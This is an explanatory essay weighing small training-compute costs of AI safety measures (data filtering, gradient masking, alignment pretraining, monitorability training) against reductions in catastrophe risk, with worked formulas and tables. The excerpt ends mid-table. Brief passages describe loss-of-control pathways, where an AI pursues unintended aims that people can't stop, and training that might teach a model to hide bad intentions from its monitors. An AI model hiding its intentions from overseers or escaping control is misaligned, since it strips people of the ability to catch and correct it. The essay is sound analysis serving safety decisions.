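# Weighing a small cost in training compute against a lower risk of AI catastrophe

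## The trade-off and the simplest rule for it

Companies that build large AI models can make them safer with measures that require extra computation. For example, a developer can use a program to remove material useful for biological weapons from the training text, or change the training procedure so that engineers can later delete dangerous knowledge from the finished model. Some of these measures add a few percent to the computation needed for training. Their advocates expect them to reduce, by some fraction, the probability of an AI catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes human control. Deciding whether the trade is worthwhile calls for cost-benefit analysis, the same kind that highway engineers do for guard rails. But nobody has ever observed an AI catastrophe, and informed people disagree widely about how likely one is.

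Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, developers repeatedly run text through the model, measure how badly it predicts each next fragment, and adjust the parameters slightly. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model took about 5×10^26 FLOP.

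A safety measure can use compute in two ways. Compute overhead is the computation spent on the measure itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) estimated that the classifier in their data filter used 0.83% as many operations as training the model did. An efficiency penalty is the extra training compute needed to reach the same general performance when the measure makes the model learn more slowly. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) confined biology knowledge to a removable part of a small model and found that this slowed its training on general knowledge by 6%. Overhead appears on the compute bill, but detecting a penalty requires comparing the run with one that didn't use the measure.

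### Expected value, and two ways to state a cut in risk

Suppose a cyclist owns an $800 bicycle in a city where thieves take one bicycle in ten each year. The expected loss is the probability times the loss, 10% × $800, or $80 a year. In any year the cyclist loses $800 or nothing, but across many such cyclists the losses average about $80 each. A better lock that prevents a quarter of thefts lowers the probability to 7.5% and the expected loss to $60, so it is worth up to $20 a year.

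That quarter is the relative cut in the risk of theft. The absolute cut is the fall in the probability itself, 2.5 percentage points. If the cyclist moves to a village where thieves take one bicycle in a hundred, the lock still prevents a quarter of thefts, but the absolute cut shrinks to 0.25 points and the lock is worth $2 a year.

Let p be the baseline risk, the probability of AI catastrophe within a stated period if nobody adopts the measure, and let f be the relative cut, the fraction of that risk the measure removes. The absolute cut is f × p. If f is 5%, a 10% risk becomes 9.5% and a 1% risk becomes 0.95%. A careless reader can take "cuts the risk by 5%" to mean that a 10% risk falls to 5%, an effect ten times as large.

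The averaging argument is weaker for an event that can happen only once, such as the end of human control, because the loss can't be averaged over many trials. The usual defence of averaging is that people and governments face many small risks and do best overall if they weigh them all the same way. Someone willing to give up more than averaging would justify to avoid the very worst outcome needs a different rule, which will generally favour the measure more.

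### The rule and what has to be true for it to work

Let L be the loss in a catastrophe, expressed in money, and C the cost of the measure. Without the measure the expected loss is p × L. With it, the decider faces (1 − f) × p × L and also pays C. Subtract one from the other and the simplest rule follows: adopt the measure if

f × p × L > C.

The three factors on the left are multiplied together, so a tenfold error in any one of them changes the benefit tenfold. The rule also gives a break-even value for f: the smallest relative cut that would justify the cost is C / (p × L). This form is often more useful, because someone who can't estimate f may still be able to judge whether it is above some very small number.

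One of the formula's unstated assumptions is that C is only money. But a measure that uses compute can also delay a model's release or make the model somewhat weaker, and then people who would have benefited from the earlier or better model also lose something.

The rule also assumes that the decider knows f and that the cut lasts. Uncertainty about f alone does little harm, because one can use its average, but averages can mislead when f and p are correlated. In an invented example, the world is equally likely to be dangerous, where p is 19% and the measure removes only 1% of it, or fairly safe, where p is 1% and the measure removes 9%. Multiplying the averages, 10% and 5%, gives an absolute cut of 0.5 percentage points, but the true expected cut is 0.14 points. This pattern is quite plausible for AI, because modest measures may well accomplish least in the worlds with the most risk. A ten-year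 calculation also gives full credit to a measure that only delays a catastrophe from year nine to year eleven, even though the gain is just two years.

The rule also assumes that nobody changes their behavior in response to the measure. Rivals might use the time the adopter loses to overtake it with models built less carefully. The adopter might itself take more risk because the measure has made its work safer, which economists call risk compensation. Either reaction would change p after the decider has done the calculation.

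The decider must also bear the whole loss, L. If it bears only part, it will turn down some measures that are worthwhile for everyone taken together.

### The safety tax

People who work on AI safety use "safety tax" or "alignment tax" to mean what a developer gives up to build a safer system instead of an equally capable but less safe one. ("Alignment" is the work of making an AI system act as people intend.) LessWrong's entry on the term warns that "tax" can mislead, because it covers developer time, extra compute and lost performance as well as money. The entry describes two extremes. At one, there is no tax, so a developer has no reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness, and the only choices are an unaligned AI or none. A measure that takes a few percent of compute is close to the no-tax extreme.

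*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with the idea and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with spreading the term. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has a reading list for the term, and its oldest item is a February 2017 page by Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment adds. In a 2019 talk at the EA Global conference, which he shared in the post *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano distinguished getting companies and governments to pay the tax from reducing it, either by finding safer methods that have smaller disadvantages or by favouring kinds of AI that are easier to align.

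Two years later, Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured a tax of this kind in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They tested models of different sizes with and without a long text before each task. The text contained fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. On two sets of programming problems, the small models did significantly worse with the text, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On a test of predicting words in passages, the text slightly reduced performance at every size. So the tax can be negative, at least for an intervention this light, though Askell and colleagues cautioned that more intensive interventions might still reduce performance.

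Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post published no later than January 2023, judging by a link on LessWrong's *Alignment tax* page. A performance tax is the ability a model loses compared with an unaligned baseline. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra computation the model needs, when in use, to regain that ability. If the safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (He puts the tax at 40% for a model that produces four answers on a tenth of tasks, but counting only the extra answers, as in his first example, gives 30%.) A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including staff, compute and payments to human raters. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, his rough guess was 5 to 20% of the cost of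 developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. He thought most of that sum would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a trained model and having one safe enough to release. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, and about three once the tools existed.

A developer facing a 6% efficiency penalty can keep its budget fixed and accept a slightly weaker model, rent 6% more chips, or run its existing chips for 6% longer. The first option burdens customers, the second shareholders, and the third everyone waiting for the model.

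Recent papers often use the term more narrowly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the general performance a model loses when developers fine-tune it on safety data, and *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) notes earlier work that applied the term only to lost reasoning ability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both lost capability and the difficulty of implementing a method. A claim that a method has "a low safety tax" may therefore be correct without counting the compute used in training.

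### Three deciders, three answers

The developer pays C, and it can lose at most what it owns. Its executives and staff would suffer in a catastrophe like anyone else, but once the company is worth nothing, further deaths among the public add nothing to its financial loss. A government counts the losses and costs of its own citizens. Humanity as a whole is more a standpoint than a decision-maker, since nobody has the authority to spend on its behalf, but from that standpoint everyone's losses and costs count, wherever they live and perhaps whether or not they have been born yet.

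Suppose a hypothetical measure costs $20 million and lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a million. If a catastrophe would cost the developer $1 trillion, a country with 4% of the world's population $40 trillion, and the world $1,000 trillion, the measure's expected benefit is $1 million for the developer, $40 million for the country and $1 billion for the world. The developer should refuse it and the other two should accept. If the reduction is only one in ten million, the country's benefit drops to $4 million and its government should refuse as well, while the world's benefit is $100 million, still more than the cost.

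Decision-makers differ in f and in cost as well as in L. A developer acting alone can remove only the risk from its own models. A government that imposes the measure on every developer in its jurisdiction gets a larger f at a larger total cost, but hardly any of that cost falls on its own budget.

Competition lowers the developer's answer further. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch so easily. His example was DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he noted that the products differed in other ways too. He argued that even a monopolist has reasons to limit the tax, since a weaker model is worth less to customers and each day of delay forgoes revenue. But most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to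 unaligned models of similar size, so in that case the safer product was also in the company's interest. That overlap is harder to count on for measures that customers can't see, such as a filter on the training data. Those measures are where the EA Forum's two ways of getting developers to accept the tax, persuading individual actors and helping groups to coordinate, are most needed.

### The running case

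Take a developer about to start a large training run and considering one safety measure. Every value in the table is illustrative.

| Quantity | Illustrative value |
| --- | --- |
| Cost of the training run | $1 billion |
| Cost of the measure | 1% of training compute; in a second version, 6% |
| Baseline risk (p) over ten years | 1% or 10% |
| Relative cut (f) | 5% |
| Absolute cut (f × p) | 0.05 or 0.5 percentage points |
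| Loss in a catastrophe (L) | open, since it depends on the decider and on the value of a life |

The cost figures have real counterparts. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) projected from the trend since 2016 that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The extra compute for the two versions of the measure is close to the 0.83% that O'Brien and colleagues reported for models with 6.9 billion parameters and the 6% that Shilov and colleagues reported for models with 254 million. Both sizes are far smaller than any model a $1 billion run would produce.

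The $1 billion covers only the final run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that such runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute, with most of the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Company budgets are larger still. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

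The risk figures have no such support. The two values of p are round numbers far enough apart to show how much the baseline matters, and the 5% is an assumption that no experiment has tested.

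## Measuring the compute cost and converting it into money and days

A measure that takes 1% of training compute would add $10 million to the illustrative $1 billion run. That figure covers only the compute overhead. The measure may also make training less efficient. It can also remove useful ability in the area it targets. For example, a model that never learned virology can't help a vaccine researcher, and additional general training won't fix that. Some measures also make the finished model more expensive to run, which adds to the cost of every answer.

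### Reading an efficiency penalty off two training curves

During training, developers track the loss, a number that shows how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word). The loss falls quickly at first, then more and more slowly as training uses more compute. To find a measure's penalty, developers can train two models on the same compute budget, one with the measure and one without, and check when the ordinary model reached the other model's final loss. If it did so after 94% of the budget, the penalty is 6% of the compute.

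A half-finished run makes a poor yardstick, because developers usually shrink the adjustments to the parameters toward the end of training and the loss drops further when they do. Shilov and colleagues used finished models instead. They trained four ordinary models with 34 to 254 million parameters, gave each about twenty tokens of text per parameter, and fitted a scaling law, a formula that links loss to compute:

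ℓ = α × C^(−β)

Here ℓ is the loss, C is the training compute, and α and β are fitted constants. Solving for compute gives the amount an ordinary model would have needed to reach a given loss, C_eq = (α / ℓ)^(1/β). The penalty is 1 − C_eq / C.

In this form, the penalty is the share of compute that is wasted. With a 6% penalty, a developer needs 1 / (1 − 0.06) times the compute, or 6.4% more, to recover full performance. The difference between 6% and 6.4% hardly matters, but a 38% penalty means the developer needs 61% more compute.

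Under the same law, 1% more compute improves general performance very little. If β is 0.05, an illustrative value, 1% more compute lowers a loss of 2.000 to 1.999. An increase of 6% lowers it to 1.994, and even doubling the compute lowers it only to 1.932.

But because the curve is flat, a developer whose safety measure raises the loss by 1% needs 22% more compute to bring it back down, assuming the same β. Making up for a drop in general performance that looks trivial may therefore take far more compute than the measure's overhead.

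### What four measures cost in experiments

The data filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested on models with 6.9 billion parameters worked in two steps. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed a keyword check, and a small classifier screened the rest. The filter took 2.62×10^20 operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14×10^22 used for training. About 70% of the filter's compute went to preparation, mainly running a larger language model to label and write example documents for training the classifier. The other 30% went to filtering the actual training data.

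The 0.83% overhead and the figure of about 8% of pretraining documents removed may appear together, but they come from different versions of the filter. In the version that removed 8%, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier for the pretraining text and removed everything the keyword list flagged. They used the classifier only for the last, higher-quality portion of the text, and the overhead was 0.61%.

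The number of operations is also a poor guide to cost, because developers pay for chips by the hour. The filtering run used 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours, while training one model took 15,632 chip-hours. Filtering therefore cost 18% as much as a training run, a higher share than its operations would suggest, presumably because it kept the chips much less busy than training did. The developer pays for filtering only once per dataset, however many models it trains on the result.

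The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the targeted biology and withstood far more hostile retraining than models with safeguards added afterwards, although they could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated ability. On four general tests, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1% and the four filtered versions averaged between 55.5% and 57.9%. These results don't prove that the penalty is zero. Filtering biology is unlikely to have raised a model's average by almost two points, so differences of that size are probably mostly noise, which could easily hide a penalty of several percent.

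Shilov and colleagues measured the compute penalty directly for Selective Gradient Masking, a method they used to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model. In each layer they reserved 64 of 4,096 hidden units and one of 32 attention heads for biology. Training on Wikipedia articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved parameters, which they set to zero after training. They report a penalty on general knowledge of 5% in some parts of the paper and 6% in others. The penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment was 38%. On biology, the model did about as well as an ordinary one trained on 1% of the compute.

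They also tried deleting the biology articles and spending the same compute on other text. That model did better on general knowledge than the unfiltered one, by the equivalent of 10% more compute, and lost only 7% on the neighbouring subjects. Compared with deletion, masking loses the equivalent of about 14% of the compute, but it removes biology more thoroughly when the labels are unreliable, since articles filed under other headings also contain some.

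The 10% gain is surprisingly large, because biology made up only 3.7% of the text and replacing it supplies at most about 4% more of everything else. A small model may also benefit from having less to remember. Alternatively, the conversion from loss to compute may be off by several percentage points, in which case the 6% figure is no more reliable than the 10%.

Small changes in a method can greatly affect the results. An earlier form of the same technique, which interferes more with how the training signal travels through the network, finished at about the level the filtered model had reached after 20% of its training. A developer might want to keep the biology part switched on for trusted users such as medical researchers, but under the standard settings that version had also learned biology badly, with an 85% penalty. Looser settings reduced this to 30%, with a 3% penalty on neighbouring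 subjects and a 1% gain on general knowledge, but removal afterwards was somewhat less thorough.

*Alignment Pretraining*, from Geodesic Research, added training text instead of removing it. Language models wrote millions of documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts as its developers would want. These documents made up about 1% of the training text for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Those models then picked the unsafe option much less often in multiple-choice scenarios, and much of that improvement survived later training.

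One percent more text means about 1% more training compute, or 200 of the roughly 20,000 H100 chip-hours that each run took. Writing the documents costs compute as well. If a model with 32 billion parameters had written all 5.5 billion tokens of them, at two operations per parameter per token, that would have come to roughly another 1%. (Geodesic used several models, some smaller and some of undisclosed size, so this is only a rough guide.)

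The drop in test scores is more worrying than the 1% compute overhead. Averaged over seven benchmarks, scores fell from 49% to 45% when the documents ran all through training and to 47% when Geodesic added them near the end. The late versions used a tenth as many documents and kept most of the safety gain. *Alignment Pretraining* describes the drop as a minimal safety tax. It looks small in benchmark points, but it might not be small in compute. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times the compute raises the average by 20 points. Winning back two points would then take 26% more compute, and winning back four would take 58% more. The drop might also be due to chance. Geodesic couldn't afford repeat runs to see how much scores vary, and in the late versions scores on one arithmetic test rose slightly.

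Other measures add little computation during training but more when the model is used. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained models so that this reasoning carries more information about the answer that follows. In one experiment they first taught GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly, which saves computation but makes the reasoning less complete and harder to follow. Their method then recovered 56% of the lost readability on a set of science questions and gave up about 20% of the computation saved. On competition mathematics it recovered 24% and gave up 27%. Performance held steady or improved on the mathematics and on one other test set.

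The method also has a training overhead, though probably a modest one. It reuses answers that the standard training procedure already generates, but scores each answer against every chain of reasoning sampled for the same question. With eight samples, that is 64 scorings per question.

Multiplying a running overhead by the compute the model will use over its working life puts it on the same scale as a training overhead. For illustration, if customers' use takes twice as much compute as training did, making every answer 3% longer adds as much compute as a 6% training overhead.

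### Whether the percentages hold for larger models

By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 took about 16,000 times as much training compute as O'Brien and colleagues' models, and about 65 million times as much as Shilov and colleagues' largest model. Applying a percentage measured on the smaller models to training runs this much larger requires a reason to think the percentage stays the same.

For a fixed filter there is a good reason to think that it falls. Training compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, while a filter reads each token once no matter how large the model is. Let the model have P parameters, and let a classifier with Q parameters read a share e of the text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token and reading takes about two, so the overhead is

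e × Q / (3 × P).

If the model is a hundred times larger, the overhead falls by a factor of a hundred. The preparation costs don't grow with the model, so their share falls even faster. O'Brien and colleagues thought the share might fall for larger models.

But a developer might not keep the same filter as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If so, a larger model needs a more accurate filter, and probably a larger classifier. A classifier with a tenth of the model's parameters that read every document would add 3.3% to training compute at any scale. If a keyword list first cleared 92% of the text and the classifier read only the rest, it would add about 0.3%. Either amount is manageable, but the second design is plainly better.

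No such argument applies to an efficiency penalty. The penalty stays constant if the measure leaves the slope of the scaling law, β, unchanged, but even a tiny change in slope has a large effect over a long extrapolation. For example, if the measure lowers β by 1%, from 0.05 to 0.0495, a 6% penalty grows to 21% over a 65-million-fold increase in compute. If it raises β by the same amount, the penalty becomes a 12.5% gain. Nobody would notice either change in a set of small models. The 6% figure is therefore almost useless for predicting the penalty on a frontier model (one of the largest and most capable of its time) unless someone also measures how the penalty changes with compute.

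A developer can do that by repeating the comparison at several sizes, but the tests also use compute. One pair of runs, each at a hundredth of the final scale, takes 2% as much compute as the final run, which is twice what the less demanding illustrative measure would add. The tests are easier to justify if the developer expects to use the measure in several generations of models.

### Measures that pay for themselves

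In 2024 the post *The case for a negative alignment tax* argued that the best safety measures would make models more capable, so that developers would want them anyway. Its main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The leading companies all adopted this method, and the post attributed that to competition, since the method made their models much more useful. The post also quoted a 2022 report in which Anthropic found that such training improved the abilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

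One commenter objected that the gain comes from rewarding helpfulness. If the raters had judged only usefulness and ignored harm, the model would probably have been at least as capable, so the safety part still has a cost. Another wrote that spending on safety has a cost whenever the same money would have bought more capability elsewhere. The reply was that some safety techniques might be the cheapest way to gain certain capabilities.

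Both sides are partly right, because they use different baselines. Training a model with human feedback has a negative cost compared with skipping that training, and probably a positive one compared with building the most capable model the same money could buy. The right baseline for a decision is what the developer would otherwise have done. Against that baseline, a measure that every company adopts for commercial reasons costs nothing extra, but it also can't be counted as reducing risk, since the baseline risk already includes its effect. The 10% gain from deleting biology articles also depends on the baseline. It is a gain over using all of Wikipedia, and a developer that chose its text purely for general performance might gain more.

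Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, offers a theory of when safety and capability conflict. At each layer, a model's internal state is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that shifting this point in one direction makes the model safer and that shifting it in another makes the model better at some task. Safety training can move the point by a distance of at most B. If α is the angle between the two directions and K is the change in ability, the largest possible gain in safety is

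S = K × cos α + sin α × √(B² − K²).

If the developer keeps the ability exactly as it was, K is zero and the gain is B × sin α. The developer gets all of B at a right angle, 87% of it at 60 degrees, and only 34% at 20 degrees. Young defines the tax rate as the square of cos α, which is 25% at 60 degrees. This rate measures how far two directions overlap and is not a percentage of compute.

Squaring also discards the sign, so the tax rate is as high near 180 degrees as it is near zero. Young treats an angle near zero as the hardest case, but the formula then gives S = K, so safety and ability rise together. The conflict comes near 180 degrees, where every gain in safety reduces ability by an equal amount. Elsewhere Young derives a "negative tax" for cases where the improvement a developer wants points partly toward safety. This is a geometric version of the claim about human feedback.

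The theory also predicts how the tax rate changes with model size. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features have to overlap a little. Under Young's assumptions, the part of the tax rate that comes from this accidental overlap is about m / d, where m is the number of abilities unrelated to safety and d is the number of dimensions. With, say, 40 such abilities, it is about 1% at d = 4,096 and 0.24% at d = 16,384. If m grows as fast as d, this part doesn't shrink. Other abilities overlap with safety because they draw on the same skill or knowledge, and a larger model won't separate them. Young's examples are chemistry and persuasive writing, which shares much with manipulation.

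Young proposes testing the theory by measuring the angles before safety training and checking whether the tasks with the highest tax rates lose the most. Until someone runs that test, the theory is mainly a way to organise the question. Young acknowledges that the older findings that fit it would fit any model based on angles. The theory also describes small adjustments to a finished model, so it doesn't strictly cover filtering or masking during pretraining. Still, a penalty of 6% on general knowledge and 38% on subjects close to biology is the sort of pattern one would expect if shared content causes the loss.

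### From percentages to money

For the illustrative $1 billion run, 1% extra compute costs $10 million and 6% costs $60 million. These figures assume that only the final run needs the extra compute, and that the extra work keeps the chips as busy as training does. The Deep Ignorance filter kept them less busy.

The latter assumption can matter much more. By Denain and Wu's ratio for OpenAI, final runs account for 9.6% of research and development compute spending, so a $1 billion run implies a total of about $10.4 billion. Filtering the text for the final run still costs $10 million, and reusing the filtered text in experiments adds almost nothing. But a change in training method that slowed all the company's research computing by 6%, including the final run, would cost about $625 million. That is an upper bound, since much of this computing isn't pretraining and the company could leave the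 measure out of most experiments. However, results from experiments without the measure might not carry over to a final run that uses it.

### From percentages to days

If the compute behind leading models multiplies by g each year, one can ask how long the trend takes to supply the compute that a measure uses up. After x years compute has grown by a factor of g^x. Setting this equal to 1 + t, where t is the cost as a fraction of training compute, gives the trend delay:

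days = 365 × ln(1 + t) / ln(g).

At an illustrative rate of g = 5, a 1% compute cost means a delay of about 2.3 days, and a 6% cost about 13 days.

Researchers also keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations, which is called algorithmic progress. If a year of this work cuts the compute required to a third (again an illustrative rate), effective compute grows by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15 a year. This shortens the delay, because the field crosses any fixed gap sooner.

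The developer could also keep the cluster it has and train for longer. For a 100-day run, the arithmetic is then very simple.

| Illustrative assumption | 1% cost | 6% cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute doubles each year (g = 2) | 5.2 days | 31 days |
| Compute grows fivefold (g = 5) | 2.3 days | 13 days |
| Fivefold growth and threefold algorithmic progress (g = 15) | 1.3 days | 7.9 days |
| Fixed cluster, 100-day run made longer | 1 day | 6 days |

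The rows for growth and the row for a longer run describe different choices. The growth rows apply to a developer that releases a weaker model on schedule, and the trend delay expresses that weakness in days. The last row applies to a developer that releases late to reach full performance. A developer that rents more chips instead spends only money. Each developer bears the compute cost in only one of these forms, so an analysis that attributes $60 million, 13 days and a weaker model to the measure counts the same cost three times.

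For small t, the trend delay is about t × 365 / ln(g) days, which is 227 × t days at g = 5 and 135 × t days at g = 15. Extending a run adds t times its length in days. Extending therefore takes less time than the trend delay if the run is shorter than 227 days, or 135 days with algorithmic progress included.

Overhead may not delay the final training run, because a developer can filter its text while the previous model is still training. An efficiency penalty can't be moved earlier in this way because it always occurs during the run.

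The trend delay stays the same from one model to the next. A company whose models are always 6% of compute behind where they could have been is always about 13 days behind. But if the company instead trains longer on a fixed cluster, and each run can begin only when the last one ends, the delays add up. Six days lost on every run become thirty after five runs, unless the company adds chips.

How much a delay of this length matters depends on what people lose by waiting and on whether rivals use the time.

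### Where the conversion breaks down

The formula treats all of a developer's compute as if it went into one run. If final runs use 9.6% of the total, a developer could cover a 6% penalty on the final run by moving 0.6% of its research compute from experiments to that run. At g = 5, the trend delay is then 1.3 days, a tenth of the original figure. But algorithmic progress comes from experiments, so a measure that slows or complicates them reduces the growth rate itself, and t doesn't include that harm.

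A single figure for general performance also hides larger losses in some subjects. If Shilov and colleagues' 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment held for a large model, the trend delay in those subjects would be about 108 days at g = 5, against about two weeks for general knowledge. A company that sells mainly to hospitals should probably use the larger number. The conversion makes no sense for the dangerous knowledge itself, because the developer doesn't want to recover that knowledge.

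Actual releases don't follow a smooth curve, either. A company that releases a new model every few months often has enough slack in its schedule to absorb a two-day delay. But if the delay makes it miss a fixed date, such as the end of a contract for rented chips, it can lose weeks. The formula gives something like an average over these cases, so it works better for comparing measures than for predicting a launch date.

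The most serious problem arises if AI systems do a growing share of AI research, because a weaker or later model then slows the work on its successor. Suppose the measure sets every generation back by D days, and each day of lag in one generation adds k days to the next. If k is below 1, the total lag approaches D / (1 − k). With D at 13 days, that limit is 26 days if k is 0.5 and 130 days if k is 0.9 (both values of k are illustrative). If k is 1 or more, the lag grows without limit.

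## Estimating how much the measure lowers the risk

An exam can show that a filtered model knows less biology, but not how much safer that makes the world. No experiment can measure that directly, because nobody can run one in which the catastrophe happens. To estimate the relative cut in risk, f, from the exam results, an analyst can split the baseline risk into pathways, the distinct ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and estimate the measure's effect on each. In misuse pathways, people use a model to do harm, for example by designing a biological weapon. In loss-of-control pathways, an AI system pursues aims that nobody intended and people can't stop it. Other pathways include wars that AI systems make more likely.

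Let s be a pathway's share of the baseline risk and e the fraction of that pathway's risk that the measure removes. Then

f = s₁ × e₁ + s₂ × e₂ + s₃ × e₃ + …

with one term per pathway. The shares have to add up to 100%, so each imaginable catastrophe belongs under one pathway only, even an awkward one in which a terrorist releases an AI system that then escapes everyone's control.

Suppose biological misuse accounts for 10% of the risk, and a data filter removes 60% of that pathway's risk without affecting the others. Then f is 6% if every developer uses the filter. If only this developer uses it, and its models account for a third of the pathway's risk, f is 2%. Even a perfect filter on every model couldn't raise f above 10%, the pathway's share. The 5% in the running case therefore corresponds to either a narrow measure that many developers adopt or one that acts on a larger pathway, such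 as a measure that removes a tenth of a pathway holding half the risk.

There is little evidence about the shares. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts chose, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. More experts chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) than any other risk, and 23.5% chose power centralization. Random choices would have given every risk 12.5%, so the experts agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. An expert can also worry about harm from a source in the next five years without expecting it to cause a catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the probability of catastrophe into four probabilities and notes that nobody seems to have asked experts to estimate any of them. For now, an analyst has to guess the shares and try several values.

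### What shrinks the figure

The 60% in the example would normally come from a test, and a test measures a proxy. O'Brien and colleagues used a multiple-choice exam on harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, but an attacker needs far more than that knowledge. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with a doctorate in microbiology, says in Scripps News's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the temperature, order and surroundings of every laboratory step have to be right, and that an attempt would more likely fail than work. If practical work is the main obstacle, removing book knowledge lowers the risk less. Tests for loss of control have a similar gap, because a model that picks the safe option in a written scenario might behave differently when it controls real computers.

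A test score can also understate how much the measure lowers the risk. If an attacker needs five separate facts and the model has lost 60% of such facts at random, it still knows all five only about 1% of the time. This calculation overstates the benefit, since the attacker can look up some of the missing facts.

Besides looking things up, a malicious user can switch to another company's model, or to an older one that anybody can download and modify. O'Brien and colleagues found that no defence they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it relevant documents. Because of these substitutes, a developer's share of users is a poor guide to its share of the risk. If every user it turns away finds an equally good model elsewhere, the measure does not lower the risk.

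The reduction in risk also depends on how well the filtering is done. Researchers who publish a filter have usually tuned it carefully on one collection of text. A company that applies it to text in a hundred languages, and to images and video, will miss more of what the filter is meant to remove.

The estimate also depends on how much the new measure overlaps with existing safeguards. For example, current safeguards might stop 80 of 100 people who try to misuse a model, and the new measure alone might stop 60. If the two work independently, the new measure would stop 12 of the remaining 20, cutting the remaining risk by 60%. If it mainly stops clumsy attackers, whom current safeguards already stop, it may add almost nothing. To find out, a developer has to test the new measure with the existing safeguards switched on.

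Finally, the effect may shrink as models become more capable, because they might work out the missing biology from the chemistry they learned, or find it online without help.

The table applies illustrative multipliers for all of these to the example.

| Adjustment | Illustrative multiplier | Relative cut that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test result, with every developer adopting | none | 6% |
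| Only this developer adopts | 1/3 | 2% |
| The test overstates the effect on real harm | 1/2 | 1% |
| Half of the attackers find a substitute | 1/2 | 0.5% |
| The company's version works less well | 9/10 | 0.45% |
| Existing safeguards already stop some of the same attacks | 2/3 | 0.3% |
| The effect fades in later models | 1/2 | 0.15% |

The last figure is a fortieth of the first, although no single adjustment looks extreme. A long list of discounts risks double counting. For example, an attacker who supplies the missing documents could be counted under both the test and the substitutes. It's also easy to stop adding discounts once the final figure looks right.

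### When the measure adds risk

Some of the effects in the formula can be negative. Suppose the filter removes 60% of the risk from the biological pathway but adds 15% to the risk from a loss-of-control pathway that accounts for half of the total risk (both figures illustrative). Then f is 6% − 7.5%, or −1.5%, and the developer would spend compute on a filter that makes a catastrophe more likely.

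Training that penalizes a model for showing bad intentions, for example, might teach it to hide them, and then the people monitoring it would catch less. Removing a model's knowledge of virology also removes its help with vaccines, which people would need if somebody started an outbreak with a different model. This worry isn't only theoretical, because Shilov and colleagues found a 38% penalty on neighbouring subjects. Testing only the targeted pathway would miss these effects, so a developer should also test for side effects on the largest pathways, where a small percentage increase in risk does the most harm.

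### Published estimates of the baseline risk

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is close to the definition of catastrophe used here, but the question has no deadline. In the 2023 round, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) analysed, the 1,321 researchers who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

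AI Impacts collected its next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, based on the quartiles in the commentator Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Only about 10% of those invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

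The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. In May and June 2026 it asked about a narrower event, in which AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It also asked for separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

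| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
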